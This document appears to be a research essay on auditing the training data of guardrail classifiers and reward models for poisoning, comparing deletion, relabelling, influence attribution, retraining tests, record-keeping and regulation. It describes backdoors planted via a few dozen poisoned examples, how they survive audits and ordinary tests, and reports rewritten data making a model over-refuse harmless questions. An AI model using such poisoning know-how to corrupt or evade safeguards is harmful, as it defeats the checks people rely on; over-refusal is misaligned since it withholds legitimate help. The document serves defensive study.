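Relabelling a preference pair means reversing the preference, and experiments on ordinary noisy data suggest that deleting the pair is usually safer. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) had six public reward models vote on every pair in four datasets. They treated a pair as unreliable if most of the models disagreed with its label, then either deleted the unreliable pairs or reversed their labels, and trained chatbots on the results. A separate reward model scored the chatbots, and deletion beat reversal on all four datasets. The gap was largest on a safety dataset,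 where the average score was 8.5 after deletion, 3.2 after reversal and 6.3 without cleaning. Yeh and Li also read 50 of the unreliable pairs from another dataset and found that many had a vague prompt and no good response, and that some of the labels were correct.

Min and colleagues improved their reward models by reversing labels, but they had first flipped many of those labels themselves. Reversing a label therefore makes sense when reviewers have confirmed that it is backwards. If the only evidence is a score, deleting the example is safer.

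In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that rewriting influential training examples had much stronger effects than deleting them. They ranked 64,000 examples by their estimated influence on whether a chatbot declines to answer unanswerable questions. They took 1,600 examples from each end of the ranking and tried deleting them, doubling their weight, or replacing their responses with ones that declined to answer. They also made the same changes to random examples. Across four models, deletion and extra weight had weak, erratic effects that sometimes went in the wrong direction, while rewriting worked consistently. In a 7-billion-parameter model, rewriting the examples thought to discourage declining raised the share of unanswerable questions the model declined from 47% to 63%, compared with 50% after rewriting random examples.

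The researchers repeated the comparison with refusals of harmful requests. On one set of jailbreak prompts, the strongest rewriting raised the model's safety score from 79% to 88%, while it was 78% after deletion. But the model's score on XSTest, which includes harmless questions that look harmful, fell from 52% to 25%, apparently because the model refused too much.

Deletion may still work against sabotage despite these results. Luo and colleagues used ordinary data, in which thousands of other examples probably encouraged the same behaviour. Deletion can work well when a small group of examples causes the fault. In Pan and colleagues' test, it cut harmful answers from 50% to 5%. Rewriting a response is a poor way to test whether it caused a fault, because the new response adds a lesson that the original data didn't contain. The model may improve even if the old response did no harm. An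 auditor can avoid this problem by deleting suspect examples to test their effect, then choosing the final remedy.

### The retraining test

In the retraining test, the auditor trains one group of classifiers without the suspects and another without an equal number of random examples, preferably with the same labels and similar subjects as the suspects. Both groups use the same settings and set of random seeds. For every run, the auditor measures the fault, the missed-harm rate (the false negative rate on ordinary harmful requests), and the false-alarm rate (the false positive rate on harmless ones).

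The random deletions show how much of an improvement comes from losing data or from retraining. A July 2026 test by Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, shows why this matters. They trained a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 ordinary conversations, after which 18.7% of its answers to a set of test questions were misaligned. They then deleted half of the data in different ways and retrained.

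| How the researchers chose 6,000 examples to delete | Bad examples deleted | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC influence | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Similar changes in hidden states | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Classifier trained on hidden states | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0% |

Deleting examples by their EK-FAC ranking removed a third of the fault, but random deletion removed a quarter, so the ranking itself added little. Comparing hidden states caught fewer bad examples than EK-FAC but halved the fault that remained, which suggests that the number of bad examples caught does not reliably predict the result of retraining.

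Rosser and Lee also applied these methods to seven ordinary chatbot habits, such as using bold type and telling users that their feelings are valid. Deleting the 10% of examples that ranked highest for a habit generally worked no better than deleting a random 10%, except for the habit of refusing harmful requests. They suspect that the model had learned most of the other habits before fine-tuning, because many of those also appeared in a model trained only on coding problems. If deleting suspect examples works no better than deleting random ones, the fault may come from the starting model or from the dataset as a whole, and deleting more suspect examples is unlikely to help.

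The auditor needs to train with several seeds because the result of a single run can be misleading. In one setting, *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) trained four models that differed only in the seed. Their final training losses were within 0.007 of one another, but their backdoor success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

The missed-harm and false-alarm rates show whether the repair made the classifier worse in other ways. A classifier that blocks every request has no missed harms, so the known fault could disappear only because the retrained classifier is stricter. Bowers and colleagues controlled for this by setting each classifier's threshold so that it flagged 1% of about 5,000 harmless queries. With that many queries, chance usually moves a 1% rate by less than 0.3 percentage points. With 1,000 harmful requests and a missed-harm rate of 6%, chance can move the rate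 by about 1.5 points, so a smaller difference between two runs is weak evidence of a real change.

An auditor can also run the test in reverse by adding the suspect examples to data that doesn't produce the behaviour. Rosser and Lee's model did not learn to refuse harmful requests from coding problems alone, but it did when they added the examples that had ranked highest for refusal. If the suspect examples make a fault reappear, the auditor has much stronger evidence that they caused it. Any model trained for this test must not be deployed.

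### When some bad examples remain

Retraining removes a fault only if the remaining bad examples are too few or too weak to recreate it. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, tested this on image classifiers with a backdoor created by 500 poisoned images among 50,000. They deleted a random part of the poisoned images and retrained. The backdoor stayed just as strong until they had deleted more than about 80% of the poisoned images, so 100 or so were apparently enough to maintain it. When they mislabelled images in two easily confused categories, the classifier improved steadily as they deleted more of the mislabelled images. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) likewise warns against treating a retrained model as the gold standard while unidentified bad data may remain.

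In another test from 2024, deleting less than a fifth of the poisoned images was enough. In *Δ-Influence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) traced poisoned images from a single misclassified test image. They used EK-FAC to compute every training image's influence on that error. They then gave the test image a random label, altered it by blurring, rotating or recolouring it, and computed the influences again. A poisoned training image tends to lose much of its influence under nearly every alteration, because the altered test image no longer matches the error that the poisoned image helped to cause. Clean images show no such pattern, so the method flags any training image whose influence drops sharply in almost all repetitions.

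Li and colleagues tried three kinds of attack on two datasets of 50,000 images, of which 125 to 500 were poisoned. Only 2.1% to 37.3% of the flagged images were actually poisoned, but retraining without the flagged images brought the attack's success rate below 5% in all six cases and hardly reduced ordinary accuracy. Plain EK-FAC achieved this in three of the six. In a further test with larger photographs, 10% of them poisoned, using five affected images as examples of the error instead of one raised precision from 49% to 67%, but ten were hardly better than five.

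In one of three attacks, the method found only 19.4% of the poisoned images, about 97 of 500, but the attack never worked after the researchers removed them and retrained the model. When they instead deleted the other 403 and kept those 97, the attack still worked every time. A few of the images were evidently responsible for most of the effect. Another of the attacks stopped working only after nearly all of its poisoned images were removed. An auditor therefore can't tell from the share of bad examples found whether removing them will fix the fault.

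When Li and colleagues traced influence from a known poisoned training image instead of from a wrong decision, the attack survived retraining on one of the two datasets. An auditor who has confirmed some bad examples should still trace from the original wrong decision.

Developers can remove the effect of bad examples without retraining from scratch. Li and colleagues found that training the existing model further on the remaining data worked about as well as retraining and took less computation. Other methods change the model's parameters directly. Goel and colleagues weakened the parameters most closely connected with the known bad examples, which removed the backdoor when they had identified only 10% of the poisoned images. But this method lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about nine percentage points on one dataset, and it failed completely on the mislabelled categories. A developer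 might use such a method as a stopgap while preparing a clean dataset.

### A hypothetical audit

This example uses invented numbers. A guardrail classifier has 33,000 training examples, of which 32 are bad, but the auditor doesn't know how many are bad. A monitoring team notices an odd feature in a harmful request that the classifier passed. Other harmful requests with the same feature also get through. The auditor collects 300 harmful requests with the feature, uses 100 to rank the training data and keeps 200 for testing. The classifier misses 97% of those 200 but only 6% of ordinary harmful requests.

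Two reviewers each read the 330 highest-ranked examples mixed with 330 random ones, which takes each of them 11 hours at a minute per example. They find 24 harmful requests that contain the feature and have the label "allowed". All 24 are among the highest-ranked examples, whereas a random sample of 330 would contain about 0.3 on average. The reviewers also find ordinary labelling mistakes in both groups, but the auditor leaves these unchanged for now so that the retraining test changes only one thing.

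Eight bad examples remain. Bowers and colleagues tried 8, 16 and 32 poisoned examples, with three training runs for each number, and found that 32 reliably created a backdoor. Eight may therefore be too few to create one, but this classifier is different from theirs, and the auditor doesn't know how many bad examples remain. The auditor trains the classifier five times without the 24 confirmed examples and five times without 24 random ones. The table also includes two later tests.

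| Deleted before training | Runs | Harmful requests with the feature missed | Ordinary harmful requests missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 random examples | 5 | 95–99% | 5.8–6.5% | 0.9–1.1% |
| 24 confirmed bad examples | 5 | 5–7% in four runs, 61% in one | 5.7–6.4% | 0.9–1.1% |
| The whole batch of 1,500 | 14 | 5–9% | 6.8–7.4% | 0.9–1.1% |
| 1,500 random examples | 5 | 94–99% | 5.8–6.6% | 0.9–1.1% |

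Random deletion had no effect, so the 24 examples caused most of the fault. The classifier's false-alarm rate is also unchanged, so it hasn't become stricter. But in one of the five runs, the remaining eight examples kept the backdoor partly working. An auditor who had trained the classifier only once would probably have seen one of the four good results and approved the release.

The developer could release one of the four classifiers that passed, but the eight bad examples that nobody has found would still be in the dataset, and the next update might bring the backdoor back. A better option is to use the version history. The 24 examples that were found all arrived in a single batch of 1,500 records. That batch is 4.5% of the dataset, so 24 records chosen at random would include only about one from it. The auditor restores the version from before the batch arrived, which also removes the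 other eight examples.

Five runs would be too few to approve the rebuilt classifier. If one run in five still had the backdoor, all five would look clean about a third of the time. With 14 runs, that chance falls below 5%, and all 14 pass. The missed-harm rate has risen by about one percentage point. Deleting 1,500 random examples didn't cause this rise, so the batch must also have contained useful data, perhaps recent jailbreaks.

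The developer decides to immediately replace the faulty classifier with the rebuilt one and accept the slightly higher missed-harm rate for now. Reviewers then read the rest of the batch, which takes about 25 hours. Knowing which feature to look for, they find the remaining eight corrupted records. The other 1,468 records can go back into the dataset, and the auditor repeats the test before the next release.

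### Common failures

Some mistakes can make an unsuccessful repair look successful, but each leaves signs that an auditor can check for.

| Failure | Sign |
|---|---|
| Deleting rare but correct examples | Errors rise in one language or subject while the average barely changes |
| Testing on the requests used for ranking | The fault disappears on those requests but not on new ones |
| Relying on one training run | Another seed gives a different result |
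| Making the classifier stricter | False alarms rise as missed harms fall |
| Stopping when the known fault disappears | Records from the same source remain unread, or the confirmed examples don't explain every known error |

Average error rates can hide the loss of rare examples, so the auditor should compare results by language, subject and kind of jailbreak, and have someone reread the deleted examples in any group that got worse.

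If a language model wrote 50 variations on one harmful request, the auditor has to put all 50 in either the ranking group or the test group. Otherwise the test would include near-copies of the requests used to choose the suspects, and a repair that worked only on those would seem to work in general.

Stopping too early is the hardest failure to notice because every measured result looks good. Someone who added 32 examples with one trigger could also have added examples with a different trigger, which no test request would contain. After removing the confirmed examples, the auditor should finish reading the source they came from, regardless of the retraining result.

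## Whether audits of safety classifiers' data should be standard practice

A developer can audit a classifier's training data by keeping records and restricting who can change them, by running attribution, or by letting outsiders check. Records and access limits are worth having for every guardrail classifier and reward model, because they require few resources and work even when nobody can recognise a bad example. The evidence for attribution is weaker, and supports using it to investigate a known fault but not yet as a routine test that every classifier must pass. Outside checks give more people access to hazardous data, so they make most sense for the few classifiers whose failure could contribute to mass casualties.

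### What an audit costs and what it might prevent

The main argument for auditing is that a few dozen bad examples can disable a safeguard, and the usual tests may not reveal it. The British government's AI Security Institute took part in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, and its *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* calls for more work on defences as models become more capable.

Auditing one classifier's data would also protect everything that relies on the classifier, which can include many products. A company may use the same guardrail for every chatbot it sells, and other companies can download a public one such as Llama Guard. Some developers also use guardrails to filter training data, so a corrupted guardrail could pass its mistakes on to other models.

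Some of these datasets are small enough for people to read in full. At a minute per example, one person could read 33,000 examples in 550 hours, or about 14 working weeks, which would cost $33,000 at $60 an hour. A rule that people must read every record would be affordable for a dataset of that size but impractical for HaloGuard's 1.26 million records, which would take one person about 11 years. The rule would also slow Sangfor's guardrail updates, each of which adds about 4,000 samples and now needs two hours of human work. Reading all the samples would take 67 hours, and new jailbreaks would keep working in the meantime.

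A rough calculation shows what the decision depends on. Let $p$ be the chance that someone has corrupted the data for a given release, $r$ the chance that the audit finds and fixes the problem, $H$ the harm it would otherwise cause, and $C$ the cost of the audit. The audit is worth its cost if

$$p\,r\,H > C$$

Suppose $C$ is $33,000, $r$ is 0.5 and $H$ is $100 million. The audit pays for itself if $p$ is above about 1 in 1,500. The expected benefit would be $50 if $p$ were one in a million and $500,000 if it were one in a hundred. Nobody has a good estimate of $p$, since no confirmed case appears to be public, so people who agree about every experiment can still disagree about whether to audit. $H$ is also uncertain, because the chatbot's own safety training may stop a request that the guardrail missed.

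The calculation leaves out the honest mistakes that audits can find even when there is no attacker. Correcting these mistakes can improve the classifier, as filtering did for the video guardrail.

### Keeping records and restricting access

Bowers and colleagues suggest that AI companies restrict internal access to the data they use to fine-tune classifiers. They think an insider might choose to corrupt this data partly because wrong labels are easy to overlook and because companies may lack a standard process for reviewing data. They leave two further defences to future work: automated review of the whole dataset and review of each change in version control. Experiments therefore don't yet show how often a second reviewer would notice a poisoned batch. Companies can justify hashes and access limits without such experiments, because a hash reveals any change to a file.

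Forethought compares three levels of protection against data poisoning. Under Plan C, a company only audits its finished models. Under Plan B, it also prevents anyone from secretly replacing a deployed model with another. Plan A adds a tamper-proof record of all training data. Forethought recommends devoting about 55% of additional research to Plan B, 40% to Plan A and 5% to Plan C.

These percentages concern research and don't imply that companies should put audits of the finished model ahead of records. Forethought considers Plan A the best long-term protection and Plan B a temporary measure. Plan B gets more of the research because the risk is higher without records, and because companies may not have a full tracking system in place if very capable AI arrives within a few years. Building such a system could take a long time for a chatbot trained on much of the public internet. A guardrail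 with 33,000 examples needs little more than ordinary version control, so its developer has less reason to wait.

One objection is that access limits don't stop people who still have access. Bowers and colleagues also point out that an insider who can't change the data could tamper with the software around the classifier. A developer can address both problems by requiring a second person to approve every change to the data or the surrounding code. This prevents one person from acting alone, though not two insiders from working together.

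Restricting access could also mean that fewer people see the data and notice mistakes. Developers can mostly avoid this by setting read and write permissions separately. For example, a whole team could read the examples while only two or three people could approve changes.

### Running attribution

The published tests are a poor basis for requiring attribution. None traced a text guardrail's decisions, and most used a far higher share of corrupted examples than a backdoor seems to need. Accidental errors, which may outnumber deliberate ones by more than a hundred to one, also make the results harder to interpret.

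Attribution could still save a lot of work. In the earlier calculation, an imperfect detector cut the reading from 550 hours to 28 and still flagged most of the bad examples. A developer can also measure the error rate of its own audit instead of relying on rates from somebody else's experiment. It can plant 30 harmless, known errors in a copy of its data and count how many the auditors find. If they find all 30, the developer can be 95% confident that they would miss less than about 10% of such errors. This result applies only to errors like the planted ones, and the developer must make sure nobody trains a deployed model on the copy.

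An alternative to attribution is to have a language model read all the training data. If each check uses 2,500 tokens, including the relevant part of the policy, checking 33,000 examples takes about 83 million tokens, which costs about $400 at $5 per million. In Rosser and Lee's test, a language-model judge also found far more of the bad examples than EK-FAC did. Developers should therefore usually start with a language model that reads everything. Attribution is more useful once someone has found a wrong decision by the classifier, especially if the examples that led to it look ordinary.

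Reading the data isn't enough either, as the Phantom Transfer experiments showed. Draganov and colleagues want developers to combine records of where data came from, audits that look for patterns across a whole dataset, and audits of the trained model. They tested model audits on their own corrupted models. When auditors asked the models direct questions about their preferences, a language-model judge flagged something odd in 100% of the evaluations, compared with 30% for a clean model. This worked much less well on models with a backdoor. Petri, a tool in which one language model questions another, gave the corrupted models about the same scores as the clean one.

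An auditor can't learn much by asking direct questions of a guardrail that outputs only a label, but could compare the network's internal activations before and after fine-tuning, which Draganov and colleagues consider a promising direction. Bowers and colleagues suggest that a language model might be able to guess a classifier's trigger from changes in the classifier's probabilities, but they haven't tested this.

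### Letting outsiders check

A company that audits itself may be relying on the person who corrupted the data. It also has a commercial reason to approve a classifier on time. *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) proposes that developers above a certain size disclose their training and fine-tuning datasets to an outside evaluator. It acknowledges that governments would need to build the expertise to assess so much data, and that developers would need strong guarantees of confidentiality.

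Confidentiality is particularly important for safety classifiers' training data. The data for a chemical weapons guardrail contain harmful requests and sometimes harmful answers, so every extra copy creates another opportunity for theft. Hausenloy and colleagues recommend restricting access to dangerous datasets and protecting training data as strictly as model weights.

An outside audit can respect those limits if the auditor works on the developer's own computers, with read-only access and no way to copy files. Much of the work, such as comparing hashes, reviewing the version history and checking who had write access, doesn't require opening any examples. A few vetted specialists can then read the examples that need expert judgment. Employers should limit how much hazardous text each person reads, because it can be distressing.

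The auditor also needs to know that the deployed classifier was trained on the approved dataset. A matching hash shows that the dataset file hasn't changed, but the developer could have trained on a different file. Hausenloy and colleagues describe an emerging set of techniques, called proof of training data, for verifying which data produced a model. If a classifier is small enough to train in an hour or so, it may be simpler for the auditor to supervise a run on the approved data, record the hash of the resulting model and later confirm that the developer deployed that model.

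### Other ways to spend the money

Instead of paying for an audit, a developer could train a second classifier on data from different sources. Suppose a corrupted classifier misses 97% of harmful requests that contain the trigger, and the second classifier misses 6%. If their mistakes are independent, only about 5.8% of those requests get past both. Nobody has to find the bad examples or even suspect that they exist. The second classifier would also catch many of the first one's ordinary misses, which an audit of its data might not prevent.

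The disadvantages are that the developer has to run another model on every request and that false alarms increase. If each classifier wrongly flags a different 1% of harmless requests, together they block nearly 2%. Assuming the classifiers make mistakes independently is also optimistic, because a request that is difficult for one is often difficult for others.

If both classifiers learned from the same public dataset, or from examples written by the same language model, one corrupted source could affect both. The developer needs an inventory of sources to rule out a shared source. A second classifier is therefore a good alternative to routine attribution, but not to keeping records. With a limited budget, a developer should probably pay for records and access limits first, then a second classifier. But for a service that handles billions of requests, running the second classifier could cost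 far more than any audit in this section.

### What current rules require

The EU's AI Act sets rules for the training data of systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 10 requires developers of these systems to have suitable practices for the origin, labelling and cleaning of their data, which must be "to the best extent possible, free of errors". Article 15 requires measures against data poisoning "where appropriate". The same paragraph begins by referring to attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit a system, so it may not cover an employee with permission to edit the data.

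Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of high-risk uses, including hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market when the rules take effect are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly.

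A guardrail for a general-purpose chatbot is in neither group. A guardrail inside a high-risk system may be covered, because Article 10 applies to the data used to develop that system. The Omnibus also clarifies that an AI system counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. This clarification matters mainly for AI in regulated products, so it doesn't make every chatbot's guardrail a high-risk system.

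From 2 December 2026, a ban applies to AI systems that can foreseeably produce non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material and lack reasonable and adequate safeguards. The regulation's preamble lists prompt guardrails and content classifiers among the possible safeguards, which count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably work. It doesn't mention checking the classifiers' training data. A developer could presumably rely on ordinary performance tests to show that a classifier works, but a classifier with a backdoor might pass them.

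*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the Act covers the cybersecurity of high-risk systems in Article 15 and that of general-purpose models in Article 55. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code of practice for general-purpose models as a voluntary tool to help companies comply.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) comes closest to requiring the audits discussed here. Its list of measures against insiders and sabotage by AI models includes "checking training data for indications of tampering". A company that signs the code must do this or justify an alternative. The measure seems to apply fairly directly to reward models, because preference pairs are part of the data that shape the chatbot. A guardrail is a separate model, and the code doesn't specify whether the measure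 covers its training data.

The code also requires signatories to test whether their safety measures work and whether anyone has subverted them. Outside evaluators normally help test the most capable models, and they should receive relevant training data "as appropriate". An evaluator could use this wording to ask for a guardrail's dataset, but the developer could argue that testing the finished classifier is enough. After a serious incident, signatories must report a root cause analysis that includes any failure of their safeguards. Attribution could help there, since the developer would already have a wrong decision to trace.

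Other guidance is broader and general enough to include a guardrail's training data, but it is voluntary. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) names data poisoning as a risk that distinguishes AI from ordinary software. It asks developers to consider poisoning when they analyse threats, and to investigate outside suppliers before working with them. *AI Data Security* (2025), a joint guide by agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, recommends tracking where data came from and using hashes and digital signatures to detect changes. NIST's taxonomy describes poisoning attacks and possible defences.

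*California SB 53* (2025) requires large developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, to publish a safety framework. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins' summary, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, the framework must explain how the company reduces catastrophic risks, secures unreleased model weights and governs its internal use of frontier models. A developer that relies on a guardrail to reduce those risks might describe how it protects the guardrail's data, but the framework's required topics don't specifically include this. The law would not cover a company that sells guardrails but trains no frontier model.

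Another California law requires developers of generative AI to publish documentation about their training data, as CalMatters notes. A guardrail or reward model that outputs only a label or score probably doesn't count as generative AI.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027 and also concern large frontier developers. From 2028, Illinois will require annual independent audits of these companies, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. These audits may cover a guardrail's training data only if the company's own safety framework includes that data.

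### What developers disclose

Developers publish some information about these datasets, but it usually doesn't help outsiders judge the risk of tampering. The HaloGuard report gives the numbers of policies and records. Sharma and colleagues explain how they generate examples but omit some details for security reasons. The experiment by Bowers and colleagues on an internal Anthropic classifier is more informative, because it shows how poisoning the data affects that classifier. They don't describe how the company protects the data.

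Safety frameworks can leave the same gap. METR's *Safety Security Framework* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer, includes training data filtering, limits on access to model weights and measures against insiders. A real developer could adopt all of these without explaining who can edit its guardrail's training data. Even a more detailed framework may not be fully public, because SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets and cybersecurity details, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points out. Under the EU code, developers report their safety measures and the limitations of those measures to regulators, and can do so confidentially.

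Secrecy is partly justified because the details of a data filter could help an attacker get past it. But a developer can publish audit results without revealing its methods. It could report how many people and AI agents can change the data, what share of records has a verified source, what share a person has read, and how many planted errors reviewers found. None of these figures would help an attacker much, and customers could use them to compare guardrails.

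### A minimum standard in three tiers

In the proposed standard below, each tier includes the work of the tiers above it in the table. The times are rough estimates for a classifier with 33,000 examples, at a minute per record. The 80 hours for setting up records is a guess, and a company without version control would need longer.

| Tier | Required work | Rough cost | Likely to catch | Likely to miss |
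|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Every guardrail classifier and reward model | Inventory, hashes, version history, restricted write access, a second person's approval for every change, and saved copies of the data and model checkpoints | 80 hours to set up and a few hours per update; almost no computing | Records with no known source, changes after approval, and many changes by one insider | Bad records from an approved supplier, edits that look reasonable, and insiders who work together |
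| 2. Classifiers that guard against severe harm or serve many products | Three language models check every record, people settle disagreements, and auditors take a planted-error test; attribution and retraining after an unexplained failure | 80 to 210 hours and about $1,200 for the full check; about 50 hours and $700 for an investigation | Wrong labels that are visible from the text, and the source of many known faults | A backdoor that nobody has triggered and whose examples look ordinary |
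| 3. Classifiers that a developer relies on to prevent mass casualties | Outsiders check the records, read the data, plant their own errors and supervise the final training run | About 640 hours | Skipped or falsified checks, and a classifier trained on unapproved data | Bad examples that no reviewer can recognise, and changes made after the audit |

The reading time in the second tier depends on how often the models disagree with one another or with the existing labels. The CourtGuard researchers changed 14% of the labels in two datasets, and at that rate people would have to read about 4,600 records. In GuardZoo, 38% of the labels needed human review, and at that rate they would have to read about 12,500. The cost of an investigation is based on the hypothetical audit in the previous section, which needed 47 hours of reading and 29 training runs. The estimate assumes that each run takes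 an hour on eight chips rented at $3 an hour each.

The second tier doesn't require routine attribution. A developer could run attribution as soon as a fault was found, using the data and checkpoints saved under the first tier. An attribution method that works well in planted-error tests could become a routine requirement later.

The time needed for the third tier can be estimated from the EU code, which gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Four people working full-time for 20 days have 640 hours, enough to read all 33,000 examples once and spend 90 hours on the records and the training run. Specialists with the right clearance would probably charge far more than $60 an hour, and there may not be many of them.

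A developer with more than a million records can't follow the second tier as written. With a dataset of HaloGuard's size and a 14% disagreement rate, people would have to read for about 2,900 hours. It would make more sense for people to review every line of the written policy and every generation prompt, and then read a sample from each subcategory. Reading five records from each of HaloGuard's 2,940 subcategories would take 245 hours. But if 32 bad records were all in one subcategory of average size, the sample would include any of them only about a third of the time. Such a developer therefore has more reason to pay for a second classifier.

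Updates need a faster process. If the second tier applied to Sangfor's batches of 4,000 samples, a 14% disagreement rate would add about nine hours of reading to each update. When a new jailbreak is spreading, a developer could release the update after the automated checks and finish the human review within a few days. The developer should be ready to restore the previous version if the reviewers find something wrong.
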